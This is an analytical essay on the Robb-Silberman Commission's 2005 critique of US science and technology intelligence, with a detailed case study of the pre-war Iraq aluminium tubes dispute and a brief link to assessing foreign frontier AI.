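# The Robb-Silberman Commission on Weak US Science and Technology Intelligence, and What It Implies for Assessing Foreign AI

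## The commission and the kind of intelligence it examined

President George W. Bush created the Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction in February 2004, eleven months after the invasion of Iraq, to find out why US intelligence had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. It is usually called the Robb-Silberman Commission after its co-chairmen, Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator and governor of Virginia, and Laurence Silberman, a federal appeals judge. The commission gave Bush its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) on 31 March 2005. The report contains 74 recommendations, and its public version is about 600 pages long.

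About a third of the report deals with Iraq. Much of the rest concerns how the US intelligence agencies work as a whole. There were 15 at the time, together called the Intelligence Community. In one short passage in the chapter on analysis, the commissioners judge the agencies' ability to assess foreign science and technology to be poor. The same ability now matters for working out how far a rival state has got with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), a task the commissioners did not consider.

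### How the commission came about

After the invasion, a US-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq for the chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that the agencies had described. David Kay led the search for six months, resigned in January 2004 and testified before the Senate on 28 January. *Efforts to Determine the Status of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing record, quotes him as saying that "we were almost all wrong". He included himself, because before the war he too had thought that the best evidence pointed to Iraqi weapons. He said the agencies had also underestimated Iran's nuclear programme, which was 18 years old and came to light through Iranian dissidents, and Libya's, which was far larger than they had thought. Because the agencies had erred in both directions, a simple habit of exaggeration does not easily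 explain their mistakes.

Kay also called for an independent commission to study the failure, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iraq Weapons Data Flawed, Congress Told* (2004). Five days after the hearing, Bush told reporters that he was putting one together and wanted to hear from Kay first, according to the White House's *Bush to Form Independent Commission to Study Intelligence on WMD* (2004).

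Democrats objected the same day to Bush's plan to choose the members himself. Nancy Pelosi, their leader in the House, Senator Joseph Lieberman and others signed a letter (Congress of the United States, 2004) urging him not to. They wrote that a panel appointed by the White House could not credibly answer one of the main questions, whether senior officials had misled Congress and the public. They pointed to the Pearl Harbor inquiry of the 1940s, whose conclusions convinced so few people that Congress had to investigate again. Bush went ahead anyway and set a deadline of 31 March 2005. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Bush names commission to probe intelligence flaws* reports that Democrats also complained that the findings would arrive only after the presidential election.

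Executive Order 13328, which Bush signed on 6 February 2004, required the commission to compare what the agencies had believed about Iraq with what the Iraq Survey Group found, and to make similar comparisons for Libya and Afghanistan. The commission also had to assess whether the agencies had the organisation, training and resources to give timely warning of weapons of mass destruction and "other related threats of the 21st Century". The order covered the spread of knowledge, expertise and technologies as well as finished weapons, and it specifically mentioned the difficulty of learning about these in closed societies. Although the commission grew out of the Iraq case, this wording allowed it to look at science and technology in general.

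Bush named seven members that day, in his *Remarks on Establishment of the Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities* (2004), and added others later. Most had made their careers in law, politics or defence. They included Senator John McCain, the former appeals judge Patricia Wald, and Admiral William Studeman, who had directed the National Security Agency, the government's eavesdropping service. The two university leaders were Richard Levin, an economist and president of Yale, and Charles Vest, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1990 to 2004. Vest also sat on the US president's council of science advisers, which made him the member closest to the subject of foreign science. The staff had technical experience too. Gordon Oehler, who ran the review of past performance, had spent 25 years in technical and managerial posts at the CIA and had headed the government's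 centre on weapons proliferation.

The commission says in *About the Commission* that it worked for a year, interviewed hundreds of people and read thousands of documents. Its report was unanimous. The classified version has 692 pages, and the public version omits two entire chapters, one on Iran and North Korea and one on covert action.

### The verdict on Iraq

In the letter with its report, the commission told Bush that the Intelligence Community had been "dead wrong" in nearly all its pre-war conclusions about Iraqi weapons. In October 2002 the agencies had stated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, that it had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them, and that it was producing chemical weapons again and held a stock of 100 to 500 tonnes. These claims proved wrong after the war, but the agencies had been right that some Iraqi missiles could fly further than the 150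 kilometres the United Nations allowed.

The commissioners gave three principal causes in their letter. The agencies could not collect good information about the Iraqi programmes, made serious errors in analysing what they did collect, and failed to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions instead of evidence. The commissioners did not list a lack of scientific knowledge as a separate cause. It could explain some of the errors of analysis, but they did not say in the letter how many.

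Silberman emphasized the third cause when he spoke to reporters. *Commission Offers Scathing Appraisal of US Intelligence* (Thomas, 2005) quotes him as saying that it was reasonable to suspect Saddam Hussein on his record, but that the agencies should have admitted that they had very little evidence and did not know. In the same article, Kay blamed the director of Central Intelligence and his deputy for making the intelligence that reached policymakers look uniform, when anyone who talked to the analysts would have found that it was not. If Kay is right, better training for analysts would be of limited use as a remedy, because their superiors could still leave out their doubts.

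The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* notes that the commission's account of Iraq largely repeats what the Senate Intelligence Committee and the Iraq Survey Group had already reported, with new detail on one unreliable defector. The commissioners went further by asking whether Iraq was typical. A senior intelligence official had told them it was a "perfect storm", a rare run of bad luck. They rejected both that view and the opposite one, that the agencies failed everywhere. They called Libya "fundamentally a success story", disagreeing with Kay's testimony of the year before. But they found that the flaws behind the Iraq judgments were "still all too common" two years after the invasion.

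### What the commission could not examine

The commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence they received. Its staff interviewed many current and former officials, but only to learn how the agencies had reached their judgments and passed them on. Silberman told reporters that the executive order did not direct the commissioners to address policymakers' use of intelligence and that they all agreed it was outside their inquiry. He also said they had not interviewed Bush or Vice President Dick Cheney, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Denounces Spy Agencies*.

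This was the gap the Democrats had feared. Before the war, Bush and his senior officials had spoken of Iraqi stockpiles as a certainty, while the agencies had hedged many of their judgments. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, whom Thomas interviewed on the day of publication, said the report left open whether the agencies had misled the administration or the administration shared the blame.

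The commission did examine whether officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions. The analysts who had worked on Iraqi weapons all said no, and the commission accepted this, but noted that they had worked in a climate that did not encourage doubt. The Arms Control Association points out that three Democratic senators had earlier claimed that officials applied pressure by repeatedly asking for the same judgments. The report is therefore good evidence on how the agencies came to be wrong, but it provides no evidence on how much their error contributed to the decision to invade.

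### How the agencies reach a judgment

An intelligence judgment starts with a question from someone who has to make a decision, such as the president, a cabinet secretary or a military commander. Officials rank these questions, and the ranking steers collection. The commission describes five kinds of collection in an appendix for newcomers:

- human intelligence, from people with access to secrets
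- signals intelligence, from intercepted communications and data
- imagery, largely from satellites
- measurement and signature intelligence, from sensors that pick up the physical traces of an event such as a nuclear explosion
- open-source intelligence, from anything public

Raw intelligence is often incomplete and sometimes planted to deceive. All-source analysts combine the secret reports, intercepts and images with public information, decide what to believe, and write up the result for the person who asked. How well they do this depends largely on what they already know. A photograph of a factory or an order for metal parts means little to an analyst who does not know what such a factory or such parts could be used for.

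The results reach policymakers in several forms, two of which matter most here. The more authoritative is the National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' formal joint judgment on a question. The National Intelligence Council, which serves the whole Intelligence Community, produces it. Agencies that disagree can record a dissent, as the State Department's intelligence bureau did in October 2002 on Iraq's nuclear programme. The commission saw two weaknesses in the format. Estimates are long, so busy readers turn to the summary of key judgments, which carries fewer caveats. And a phrase like "most agencies believe" can hide that the dissenting agency knows the subject best. The second weakness is serious on technical questions, because counting agencies gives a specialist office no more weight than a generalist one.

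The other form is the President's Daily Brief, a set of very short articles that the CIA prepared each day before the reforms of 2004. The commissioners thought the daily briefs on Iraq were more misleading than the estimate. Their headlines were stronger than the text beneath them, and daily repetition made a few sources look like many. Later doubts about a source did not always reach the people who had read the first report.

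Errors can also build up from one judgment to the next. The commission used the term "layering" for cases where analysts based a broader assessment on an earlier one without carrying over the earlier one's uncertainty.

So an estimate can fail at several points. The names used for them here are not the commission's. In a collection gap, the agencies never obtained the information they needed. In an expertise gap, they had the information, but the people judging it lacked the technical knowledge to interpret it. In a judgment gap, somebody in the system knew better, but colleagues outweighed that person, never heard from them, or held to an assumption in spite of them. New satellites or spies may close a collection gap but will not help with the other two. Hiring more scientists helps with an expertise gap but does not ensure that anyone listens to them.

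### The agencies

Eight of the 15 organisations belonged to the Defense Department in 2005, and six more to other departments. Only the CIA stood on its own. The bodies that matter most for judging foreign weapons and technology are these:

| Body | Where it sat in 2005 | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Independent | Ran human sources abroad and wrote all-source analysis for policymakers |
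| Weapons Intelligence, Nonproliferation, and Arms Control Center (WINPAC) | CIA, with staff from other agencies | Analysed foreign weapons programmes |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Defense Department | Analysed foreign militaries and ran human sources of its own |
| National Ground Intelligence Center | US Army | Analysed foreign ground forces and their weapons |
| Office of Intelligence | Energy Department | Analysed foreign nuclear weapons and the spread of nuclear technology |
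| Director of National Intelligence (DNI) | Own office, new in 2005 | Led the Intelligence Community and advised the president |

One person had both run the CIA and led the Intelligence Community until Congress split the two jobs in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004, about halfway through the commission's work. The act created the post of DNI, and Bush nominated the diplomat John Negroponte to it. The commissioners thought Congress had given the DNI "broad responsibilities but only ambiguous authorities", but they still addressed most of their recommendations to the office. Whether those recommendations were carried out therefore depended heavily on what DNIs could make the older agencies do.

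### Science and technology intelligence

Science and technology intelligence is the collection and analysis of information on what foreign states and groups can research, build and use. The commission described the people who do it as a subset of analysts, with scientific training and methods of their own, who assess threats from foreign advances in science, technology and weapons. Their work supports arms control, the defence of infrastructure, military operations and efforts to stop the spread of weapons. They work in several parts of the government, including WINPAC, the DIA, the National Ground Intelligence Center and the Energy Department.

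Intelligence about foreign science and technology is different from the science that agencies use in their own work, such as better satellites or translation software. The 2004 law gave the DNI's office a Director for Science and Technology, but that post was for scientific advances in the practice of intelligence. An agency can have excellent sensors and still employ too few people who understand what a foreign laboratory is doing.

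The commission covers the subject briefly, on pages 414 and 415 of the public report, and makes a single recommendation, number 12 in the chapter on analysis. It draws partly on a study by another body, the Intelligence Science Board, and partly on its own research, including an interview with an unnamed official, so an outside reader cannot check much of what it says. However, the commissioners listed a shortage of analysts with scientific and technical expertise among the main failings at the start of the same chapter, and they directly criticized the technical analysis in one of their findings on Iraq. The public version also leaves out classified material, so its length is a poor guide to how much the commission knew. Two pages of general criticism are still a weak basis for conclusions about a whole branch of intelligence. The Iraq chapter is a better test, because it describes in about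 200 pages what evidence the analysts had and how they interpreted it.

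## What the commission found wrong with science and technology intelligence

The commissioners wrote in *Analysis*, the eighth chapter of their report, that the agencies' ability to analyse foreign science, technology and weapons had "not kept pace with the changing security environment". They quoted the Intelligence Science Board's *The State of Science and Technology Analysis in the Intelligence Community* (2004), a study by scientific advisers to the director of Central Intelligence, which called this ability "not what it could be and not what the nation needs". A senior administration official told the commission's staff that the work was "pretty poor" and "mediocre at best".

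Besides the shortage of technically trained analysts, the commission found two specific problems. The agencies could be surprised if a state or group found an unforeseen use for a new technology that changes quickly and that almost anyone can obtain. Analysts also often described foreign technical work without relating it to the adversary's plans, strategy, policies and overall capabilities. For instance, an analyst might explain exactly how a new foreign torpedo works without telling an admiral how many the other navy plans to buy or where it would use them.

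The commissioners named five areas of most concern:

- biological attacks
- nuclear threats
- cyber warfare
- Chinese technology leapfrogging, meaning that China might skip stages of development that other countries had gone through
- the effect of commercial technologies on foreign threats

The commissioners did not rank these areas or say why they chose them. Their footnote cites a single page of the Science Board's study, which lists eleven topics, including epidemics, energy, space, global warming and biometrics, and calls the list illustrative. Artificial intelligence is on neither list. The commissioners left out six of the topics and the board's caution, which is a small case of the "layering" they criticized in the agencies. Their list is a fair record of what worried officials in 2004, but it is weak evidence of which areas mattered most.

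### Why the work had weakened

The commissioners did not explain in this passage why the agencies had fallen behind, but elsewhere in the chapter they named several causes, mostly while discussing analysts in general.

The number of analysts fell by more than 33 per cent between the late 1980s and the later 1990s. Many of the best left because they could most easily find jobs outside government, and the commissioners thought the loss of knowledge was even greater than the loss of staff. Hiring picked up slowly at the end of the 1990s, which left many junior analysts with few experienced colleagues to learn from. Scientists and engineers probably found outside jobs more easily than most analysts, but the commissioners gave no separate figure for them.

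The analysts who remained had to write constantly. Managers often rewarded them for the number of pieces they produced, particularly for the President's Daily Brief. One analyst told the commission that an office with nothing in the Brief was like a bare cupboard. Another, who worked on Iraq, gave up long-term research and then stopped reading incoming reports. He left them to a junior colleague with no expertise in Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, who picked out whatever looked interesting. The commissioners called this an unusually dramatic case.

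The President's Daily Brief typically left out technical assessments. People generally saw them as too cumbersome for a daily publication, and the officials who briefed the president were not technical specialists, so they found these assessments harder to discuss if he asked questions. Some assessments reached senior policymakers separately. But the Brief was supposed to cover the most important issues of the day, and the commissioners suspected that analysts whose work was left out concluded that it was less important.

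Managers also told the commission that they had great difficulty keeping technical analysts. Recruits expected to work on the subjects they knew, but the agencies moved them to subjects they found less interesting. The footnote in *Analysis* cites one interview with analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for foreign weapons, so it is hard to say how common this was. If it was common, a count of scientific degrees would exaggerate what the agencies knew, because it would include, for example, a chemist working on missile guidance.

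No one knew the full range of analysts' expertise across the agencies. Some agencies had contributed to a shared database of analysts' skills only on condition that other agencies could not see their entries. The commission wrote that the agencies therefore struggled to reassign analysts with the relevant skills in a crisis.

### The study behind the finding

Lawrence Gershwin, the National Intelligence Officer for Science and Technology, had asked the Intelligence Science Board for the study. Under his terms of reference, a task force was to convene in February 2003, a month before the invasion of Iraq, and report within six months. It finished in April 2004, after the failure to find Iraqi weapons had become public. Its members came from organisations such as RAND, Raytheon, the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center. The CIA released the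 report in September 2018 with the members' names removed, so for 13 years readers could not check the main source for the commission's findings.

Gershwin asked how well staffed the agencies were, what a science and technology analyst should do in a global economy, how many such analysts the agencies needed, and how else they could obtain expertise. His terms of reference already stated that the number of these analysts had fallen dramatically since the Cold War, so the task force set out to judge how much the decline mattered.

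Its answer rested on a change in who does research. During the Cold War the two superpowers funded and controlled the technologies that mattered most, such as missiles, submarines and bombers, and nearly all the experts worked for one government or the other. By 2004 companies were driving the fastest-changing technologies. The task force cited figures from the National Science Board, a US government advisory body, showing that richer countries' governments supplied less than a third of research money in 1998, down from 45 per cent in 1982. US intelligence had few people who understood biotechnology or nanotechnology, and a rival could buy much of what it wanted on the open market.

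The task force concluded from this that the United States was more likely than ever to suffer technological surprise. It used the term for both unforeseen breakthroughs outside US control and known technologies applied in unexpected ways. The figures on research money support the claim that the analysts' job had become harder, but they do not show that surprises had become more frequent, and the task force did not count any.

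It made four observations, each with a recommendation:

| What the task force observed | What it recommended |
|---|---|
| The capability falls short, especially where commercial technologies change quickly | Bring in leading scientists for at least two years each, and keep their security clearances active when they return to their old jobs |
| Agencies do not share what they learn from outside experts | Open each agency's outreach programmes to analysts elsewhere |
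| Quality is a concern, and the agencies need somewhat more analysts | Use a new staff database to find the subjects that lack cover |
| Untested assumptions harden into accepted truths | Have separate teams judge the same evidence independently, which is competitive analysis |

A fifth recommendation, on careers, asked managers to set specific goals for the promotion and development of technical staff.

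Untested assumptions were a particular danger in technical work because the agencies tended to have very few analysts with the right training on any one subject, and often only one. If that person started from a wrong assumption, no colleague knew enough to notice. Analysts might then overlook the information that would correct it, or never ask for it. Competitive analysis is the obvious remedy, but it requires at least two people who know the subject.

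Despite these problems, the task force asked for few new staff. It thought the agencies needed "perhaps several dozen" more science and technology analysts, when they were already adding 47 posts over fiscal years 2002 to 2005. It admitted that nobody had a method for calculating the right number. Personnel departments could not easily say how many such analysts they employed or what each specialized in. The task force called a comparison with Cold War staffing a poor measure in its summary, but called the same comparison troubling in the body of the report.

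The task force argued more firmly that even if the agencies hired a thousand technical analysts, their colleagues without scientific training would not necessarily know when to consult them or recognize that a problem had a technical side. If the task force was right on both points, the agencies needed to use their experts better at least as much as they needed to hire more.

Much of this advice was old. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence for the White House, examined the agencies' science and technology work in 1998. The director of Central Intelligence responded with a 1999 plan that contained many of the task force's basic proposals, including more visiting scientists, more collaboration and a return to competitive analysis. The Intelligence Science Board judged that the agencies had not pursued these proposals aggressively enough and had done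 little more than voice support for better careers.

The commission also credited the agencies with progress. The Science and Technology Expert Partnership, a programme that began in 2000, had completed 95 projects with academics, companies and government laboratories on a budget of only $2 million to $2.5 million a year. But the results tended to stay with the office that had ordered them. An analyst working on bioterrorism had no way to find out that another office had paid an expert for a paper on the subject, or to get the paper.

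### When the useful information is public

The task force's most far-reaching argument, made in one paragraph of its summary, concerns genetics and genetic engineering, a field that companies in many countries were advancing at once. The task force thought it reasonable to believe that all the valuable information about the field was in the public literature, including where the work was being done, where it was heading and who had access to it. Intelligence agencies have their greatest advantage with information that others try to hide, so they would have little to add on genetics, and the scientists who read and write that literature would understand it better. The agencies were therefore badly placed to be the ones who warn policymakers about the threat, however much they improved. The task force expected the same to become true of other technologies.

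This argument goes further than the complaint that the agencies lacked biologists, because it implies that an agency could hire good biologists and still be the wrong body to give the warning.

An unnamed member developed the idea in an appendix as a minority view. He wrote that in the 1960s the US and Soviet defence ministries did most of the world's research, and the Soviet military was trying to build much the same weapons as the American one. US analysts could therefore judge what was possible for the Soviets from what American engineers had managed to do, and needed secret evidence only to settle the small doubts that remained. He thought these conditions no longer held, because defence accounted for only a small part of the world's research and probably no adversary was still trying to copy the United States. He repeated a story in which a Chinese general told a researcher connected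 with the Pentagon that China deliberately avoided imitating the Americans so that they would not recognize what they saw. The story is third-hand, so it is only weak evidence for his point.

He concluded that the country should expect its intelligence agencies to be surprised often, even after more money and better methods. He also concluded that judgments about which technical threats are feasible should come mainly from the nation's scientists, with secret intelligence as a small part of the evidence. To show how large a change he had in mind, he imagined the president's science adviser taking charge of these judgments, drawing on scientists across the country, and working with the director of Central Intelligence to combine the results with secret reports. His one working model was a workshop that the Pentagon's missile defence office had run for years at an Air Force base to estimate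 what countermeasures low-tech countries could build.

He conceded that estimates that start from what is technically possible have a serious weakness, because they can exaggerate threats, waste money and encourage people to game budgets. He believed the country would have to rely on them anyway, and suggested a pilot project on one limited question. The weakness matters a great deal for the Iraq case. Iraq had made chemical weapons before and plainly could do so again. The agencies were wrong about whether it was doing so in 2002, and scientists reading public journals could not have told them that.

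The majority of the task force also saw limits to relying on outsiders. Biology researchers focus on the benefits of their work and often do not think about how someone might misuse it. Outside consultants know the current science but are less likely to think of unorthodox attacks or to understand foreign cultures well enough to ask the right questions. The task force noted that equipment for making biological weapons differs only slightly, if at all, from equipment for making medicines. To tell a weapons plant from a drug factory, someone has to collect details that the owner would rather hide and show them to an expert.

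The public-literature argument is therefore strong on what is scientifically possible, where outside scientists are likely to be the better judges. It is weak on what a particular government is secretly doing, because finding that out still requires secret collection and people who can recognize the technical meaning of what is collected.

Biology has remained a difficult subject since then. In *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal, Vogel wrote that discoveries in the life sciences spread quickly around the world. She warned that analysts would have blind spots in their assessments of biological weapons until they examined fundamental issues in depth. As her title indicates, she wanted them to study the social side of weapons work along with the technology.

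The commissioners kept only a mild form of the argument. They wrote in *Analysis* that the Intelligence Community might not be "the natural home" for real expertise on some topics, such as economics, where the Federal Reserve, the World Bank and private investors probably understand current market conditions better than intelligence analysts do. They suggested that relying on such experts could free analysts to look for answers that no one else has. They did not ask whether another body should take over warning about new technologies.

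### Sorting the complaints into three gaps

To tell collection, expertise and judgment gaps apart, it helps to ask what would have prevented the error: another source, a better-trained analyst reading the same file, or more attention to someone who already knew. On that test, the main complaints in the two documents sort as follows:

| Complaint | Who made it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Small or dual-use programmes are hard to observe | Intelligence Science Board, minority view | Collection |
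| Analysts understand too little about how the agencies collect | Commission | Collection |
| Too few analysts have scientific training | Both | Expertise |
| The number of analysts fell by more than a third | Commission | Expertise |
| Daily writing leaves no time to build up knowledge | Commission | Expertise |
| Managers move technical analysts off their subjects | Commission | Expertise |
| Analysts do not know the new commercial technologies | Intelligence Science Board | Expertise |
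| Analysts do not connect technical work with an adversary's plans | Both | Judgment |
| Technical papers do not get into the President's Daily Brief | Commission | Judgment |
| Agencies do not share outside experts' work | Intelligence Science Board | Judgment |
| Nobody challenges a lone specialist's assumptions | Intelligence Science Board | Judgment |

Some of these problems could be classified differently. The failure to connect technical work with an adversary's plans is a judgment gap if another analyst, perhaps a specialist on that country, knows the plans, and a collection gap if nobody does. Relying on a lone specialist is also partly a problem of expertise, because a second specialist could challenge the first.

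The judgment gap also includes two examples the task force gave of agencies not using experts available to them. Nuclear scientists with security clearances could have helped to settle the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, but the agencies did not bring enough of them into the key discussions. On biological weapons, some experts inside or outside the agencies held important contrary views, but the agencies had no organised way to find the best experts, so those views could be overlooked.

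The commission's letter to Bush listed poor collection first among the causes of the Iraq failure, yet the complaints about science and technology hardly mention it. This is partly because they come from a chapter on analysis and a study of analysts. They may also reflect past spending. In *The Role of Science and Technology in Transforming American Intelligence*, O'Connell described US intelligence as overwhelmingly centred on collection. He wrote that it had built remarkable satellites and sensors but had drawn mainly on technology and left pure science to others. His account is consistent with US intelligence being better at gathering technical data than at interpreting them.

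Cooper (2005), a member of the commission's staff, blamed the serious failures of analysis mostly on ingrained working habits inside the individual agencies. In *Curing Analytic Pathologies*, he doubted that reorganisation or a more powerful central office would fix them. Fritz Ermarth, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, accepted in his foreword that analysis needed more people and money, but warned that the agencies would waste them without better practices. Both men were writing about analysis in general. If they were right, the judgment gap would persist even in an agency full of scientists.

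### How strong the evidence is

The evidence the commission made public consists of one study and five interviews. Its staff held the interviews between 10 September and 12 October 2004 with an unnamed senior intelligence official, an unnamed senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency and unnamed administration officials. The phrases "pretty poor" and "mediocre at best" both come from one interview, and the list of five areas comes only from the study.

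The study's evidence is weaker than its confident tone suggests. It drew on surveys by the agencies' Science and Technology Intelligence Committee, which compared staff numbers at ten organisations in 1991, 1996 and 2001. The committee found continuing shortages, low coverage of some key technologies, an ageing workforce and levels of education that appeared inadequate. These findings describe staffing, and a poorly staffed office can still make accurate assessments. The committee also had an interest in the result, since it represented the specialists who would benefit from more posts.

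In June 2003 the committee also tried to measure quality by asking many dozens of analysts in its working groups to rate how well the agencies served policymakers on particular technologies. Separate questions covered the information available and the ability to analyse it, so the answers might have helped to distinguish a collection gap from an expertise gap. The CIA removed the scores from the version it released, and they would have shown only the analysts' opinions of their own field.

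The task force described some of its other evidence as anecdotal. It also relied on Gershwin's complaint that he and his staff often could not find enough technical analysis within the agencies. He was well placed to know, as perhaps the largest user of such work, but he had also commissioned the study.

No one measured how often the agencies' technical judgments were wrong. The task force reported that the agencies did not track technical questions that went unanswered or received poor answers. It could not identify a shortfall in current intelligence serious enough to be a national crisis at the level of the President's Daily Brief. It argued that the harm from new technologies lies mostly in the future, and that the country would learn it was unprepared only when something caught it off guard. That worry is reasonable, but it means that a lack of visible failures could not have counted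 as evidence against the diagnosis.

The President's advisory board in 1998, the committee's surveys, the Science Board in 2004 and the commission in 2005 all found the agencies inadequate. But the Science Board used the earlier reviews, and the commission used the Science Board's, so their agreement is weaker support than four independent findings would be. It is better evidence that informed insiders had worried for years.

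A firmer test would compare many past technical judgments, good and bad, with what later proved true. Ermarth wrote in December 2005 that there were not enough case studies of successes and failures. The task force had proposed a modest start, reopening selected controversial cases to see whether different assumptions would have led to a defensible alternative. The commission's case studies, especially the one on Iraq, make part of the firmer test possible because they compare what the agencies believed about particular weapons with what investigators later found.

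## How far missing expertise explains the errors about weapons

In November 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, the US agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the war they learned that Iraq had been trying several methods of enriching uranium and had come much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected. The agencies had also underestimated Iraq's biological weapons. Before the war they put its stock of biological agent at up to 1,000 litres, but according to the commission Iraq had produced 30,165 litres, some of it in bombs and missile warheads.

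Both mistakes came mainly from gaps in collection. Iraq had hidden the work, so even well-trained analysts had little to interpret. But the experience affected how analysts treated Iraq from then on. By 2002 they worried about another surprise like the one in 1991 and were determined not to be fooled again.

In 2002, by contrast, US intelligence agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons programs. The commission describes the evidence behind these errors in enough detail to ask whether more technical knowledge would have helped in each case.

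### The aluminium tubes

As late as December 2000 the agencies saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to restart its nuclear programme. They changed their minds largely because of aluminium tubes. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes 81 millimetres in diameter, made of a high-strength alloy called 7075-T6, and they obtained samples to examine when a shipment was seized abroad.

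The aluminium tubes could have been used as rotors in gas centrifuges or as bodies for artillery rockets. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas inside a tube, the rotor, so fast that the heavier atoms move towards the wall and the lighter ones, which a bomb needs, collect nearer the middle. The rotor has to be wide enough for the gas to flow and strong enough to survive the speed. Iraq had an 81-millimetre artillery rocket, the Nasser 81, whose body was an aluminium tube. Iraqi engineers had copied it from an Italian aircraft rocket called the Medusa.

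The CIA's WINPAC centre thought the tubes were most likely for centrifuges, and the DIA agreed. The Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for rockets. So did the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had inspected Iraq's nuclear sites for the United Nations.

The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center was the national authority on conventional weapons such as rockets, so its opinion gave the CIA more confidence. In September 2002 the centre judged it highly unlikely that the tubes were for rocket motor cases. It thought the alloy unsuitable, although Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries used it in rockets, and Iraq had declared in 1996 that the Nasser 81 was made with it. It thought the walls too thick, although they were exactly as thick as the Nasser 81's. It also thought the tolerances (the permitted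 deviations from the specified size) too strict for a rocket, but it did not know what tolerances the Nasser 81, the Medusa or comparable American rockets required.

The centre's two main rocket analysts told the commission that they had not known the dimensions of the Nasser 81, which the Energy Department had published in August 2001. They said that they had not received the department's reports and had no access to the IAEA's information. The commissioners thought the analysts should have looked harder. The analysts were rocket specialists with a real but narrow gap in their expertise, the measurements of one particular rocket. Asking the Energy Department for those measurements would have helped them more than hiring more engineers.

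The CIA also passed up a chance to check whether the tubes matched the Medusa's specifications. One of its officers suggested obtaining the specifications, but in early September 2002 the agency refused because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. Neither the CIA nor the DIA obtained them until well after the invasion.

It was harder to determine whether the tubes would work in a centrifuge. At WINPAC's request, the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory tested them and found that tubes of this diameter could enrich uranium, but badly. A prototype that Iraq had built before the Gulf War, with carbon-fibre rotors and help from German engineers, could do four to five times as much enrichment. With the aluminium tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines,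 which could have made enough for eight to ten bombs a year. The Energy Department pointed out that no country trying to acquire the bomb had ever run that many centrifuges.

WINPAC's analysts replied that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was poor. Older designs with aluminium rotors were the only ones Iraq had managed without extensive foreign help, and some of those rotors had walls more than 3 millimetres thick. The Energy Department answered that one of these, the Beams design, had never worked beyond a pilot plant. It expected Iraq to return to the better German-assisted design. The commission found the CIA's position on this question more defensible than its position on rockets, but still thought the agency had interpreted ambiguous data to fit what it already believed.

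The CIA and DIA, for example, took the strict tolerances as a sign that the tubes were for centrifuges, because such precision made them more expensive and difficult to produce. The Energy Department noted that Iraq's earlier centrifuges had required even stricter tolerances, and that precise manufacture made little sense if Iraq would have to rework the tubes substantially before using them as rotors. It added that inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision when they copy someone else's equipment. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the majority also cited the "high" price of up to $17.50 per tube, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a tube without the strict tolerances.

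Further testing did not settle the matter. A CIA contractor spun a tube at 60,000 revolutions per minute, and the estimate included this as a rough indication that the tubes were suitable. In January 2003 the contractors' first results from faster tests suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected to the method, the contractors supplied a correction, and the CIA concluded that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions per minute. The Energy Department did not accept this, although by then both sides had technical staff, samples and test results.

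The estimate recorded the agencies' positions on two questions, which the commission sets out as follows:

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Yes | Yes |
| DIA | Yes | Yes |
| National Security Agency | Yes | Yes |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | No | No |

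Neither the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images, nor the National Security Agency was an authority on centrifuges, but their support for the centrifuge theory helped put the Energy Department in the minority on a question about nuclear equipment. The CIA told senior policymakers that the agencies disagreed, but it also told them that Iraq's rocket explanation was probably a cover story, so even evidence against the theory seemed to support it.

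The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, signs that Iraq was bringing its nuclear scientists back together, and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The commissioners called this position flawed. The department's analyst admitted to them that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding, although he denied any political pressure. Technical knowledge helped the department assess the tubes but did not make it willing to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding the programme.

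The African reports were wrong because they drew on forged documents about a sale of uranium by Niger, not because analysts lacked scientific expertise. One document gave the date of a meeting as Wednesday 7 July 2000, which was a Friday. The State Department's intelligence bureau warned in October 2002 that it doubted the documents, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. The IAEA recognized them as forgeries as soon as it received copies.

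After the war, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for rockets and that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991. The former head of Iraq's uranium enrichment work told its investigators that making a rotor from the tubes was possible but impractical. Iraq also already had 500 tons of aluminium shafts 120 millimetres in diameter, and wider tubes are better for centrifuges. Some details fit the rocket explanation less well. Iraq ordered tubes to stricter specifications even though it had accepted less precise ones for its rockets before, and still did just before the war. The investigators attributed the stricter orders to bureaucracy and fear. A demanding boss wanted quick results, and engineers tightened the specifications in the hope of better accuracy, or to look effective.

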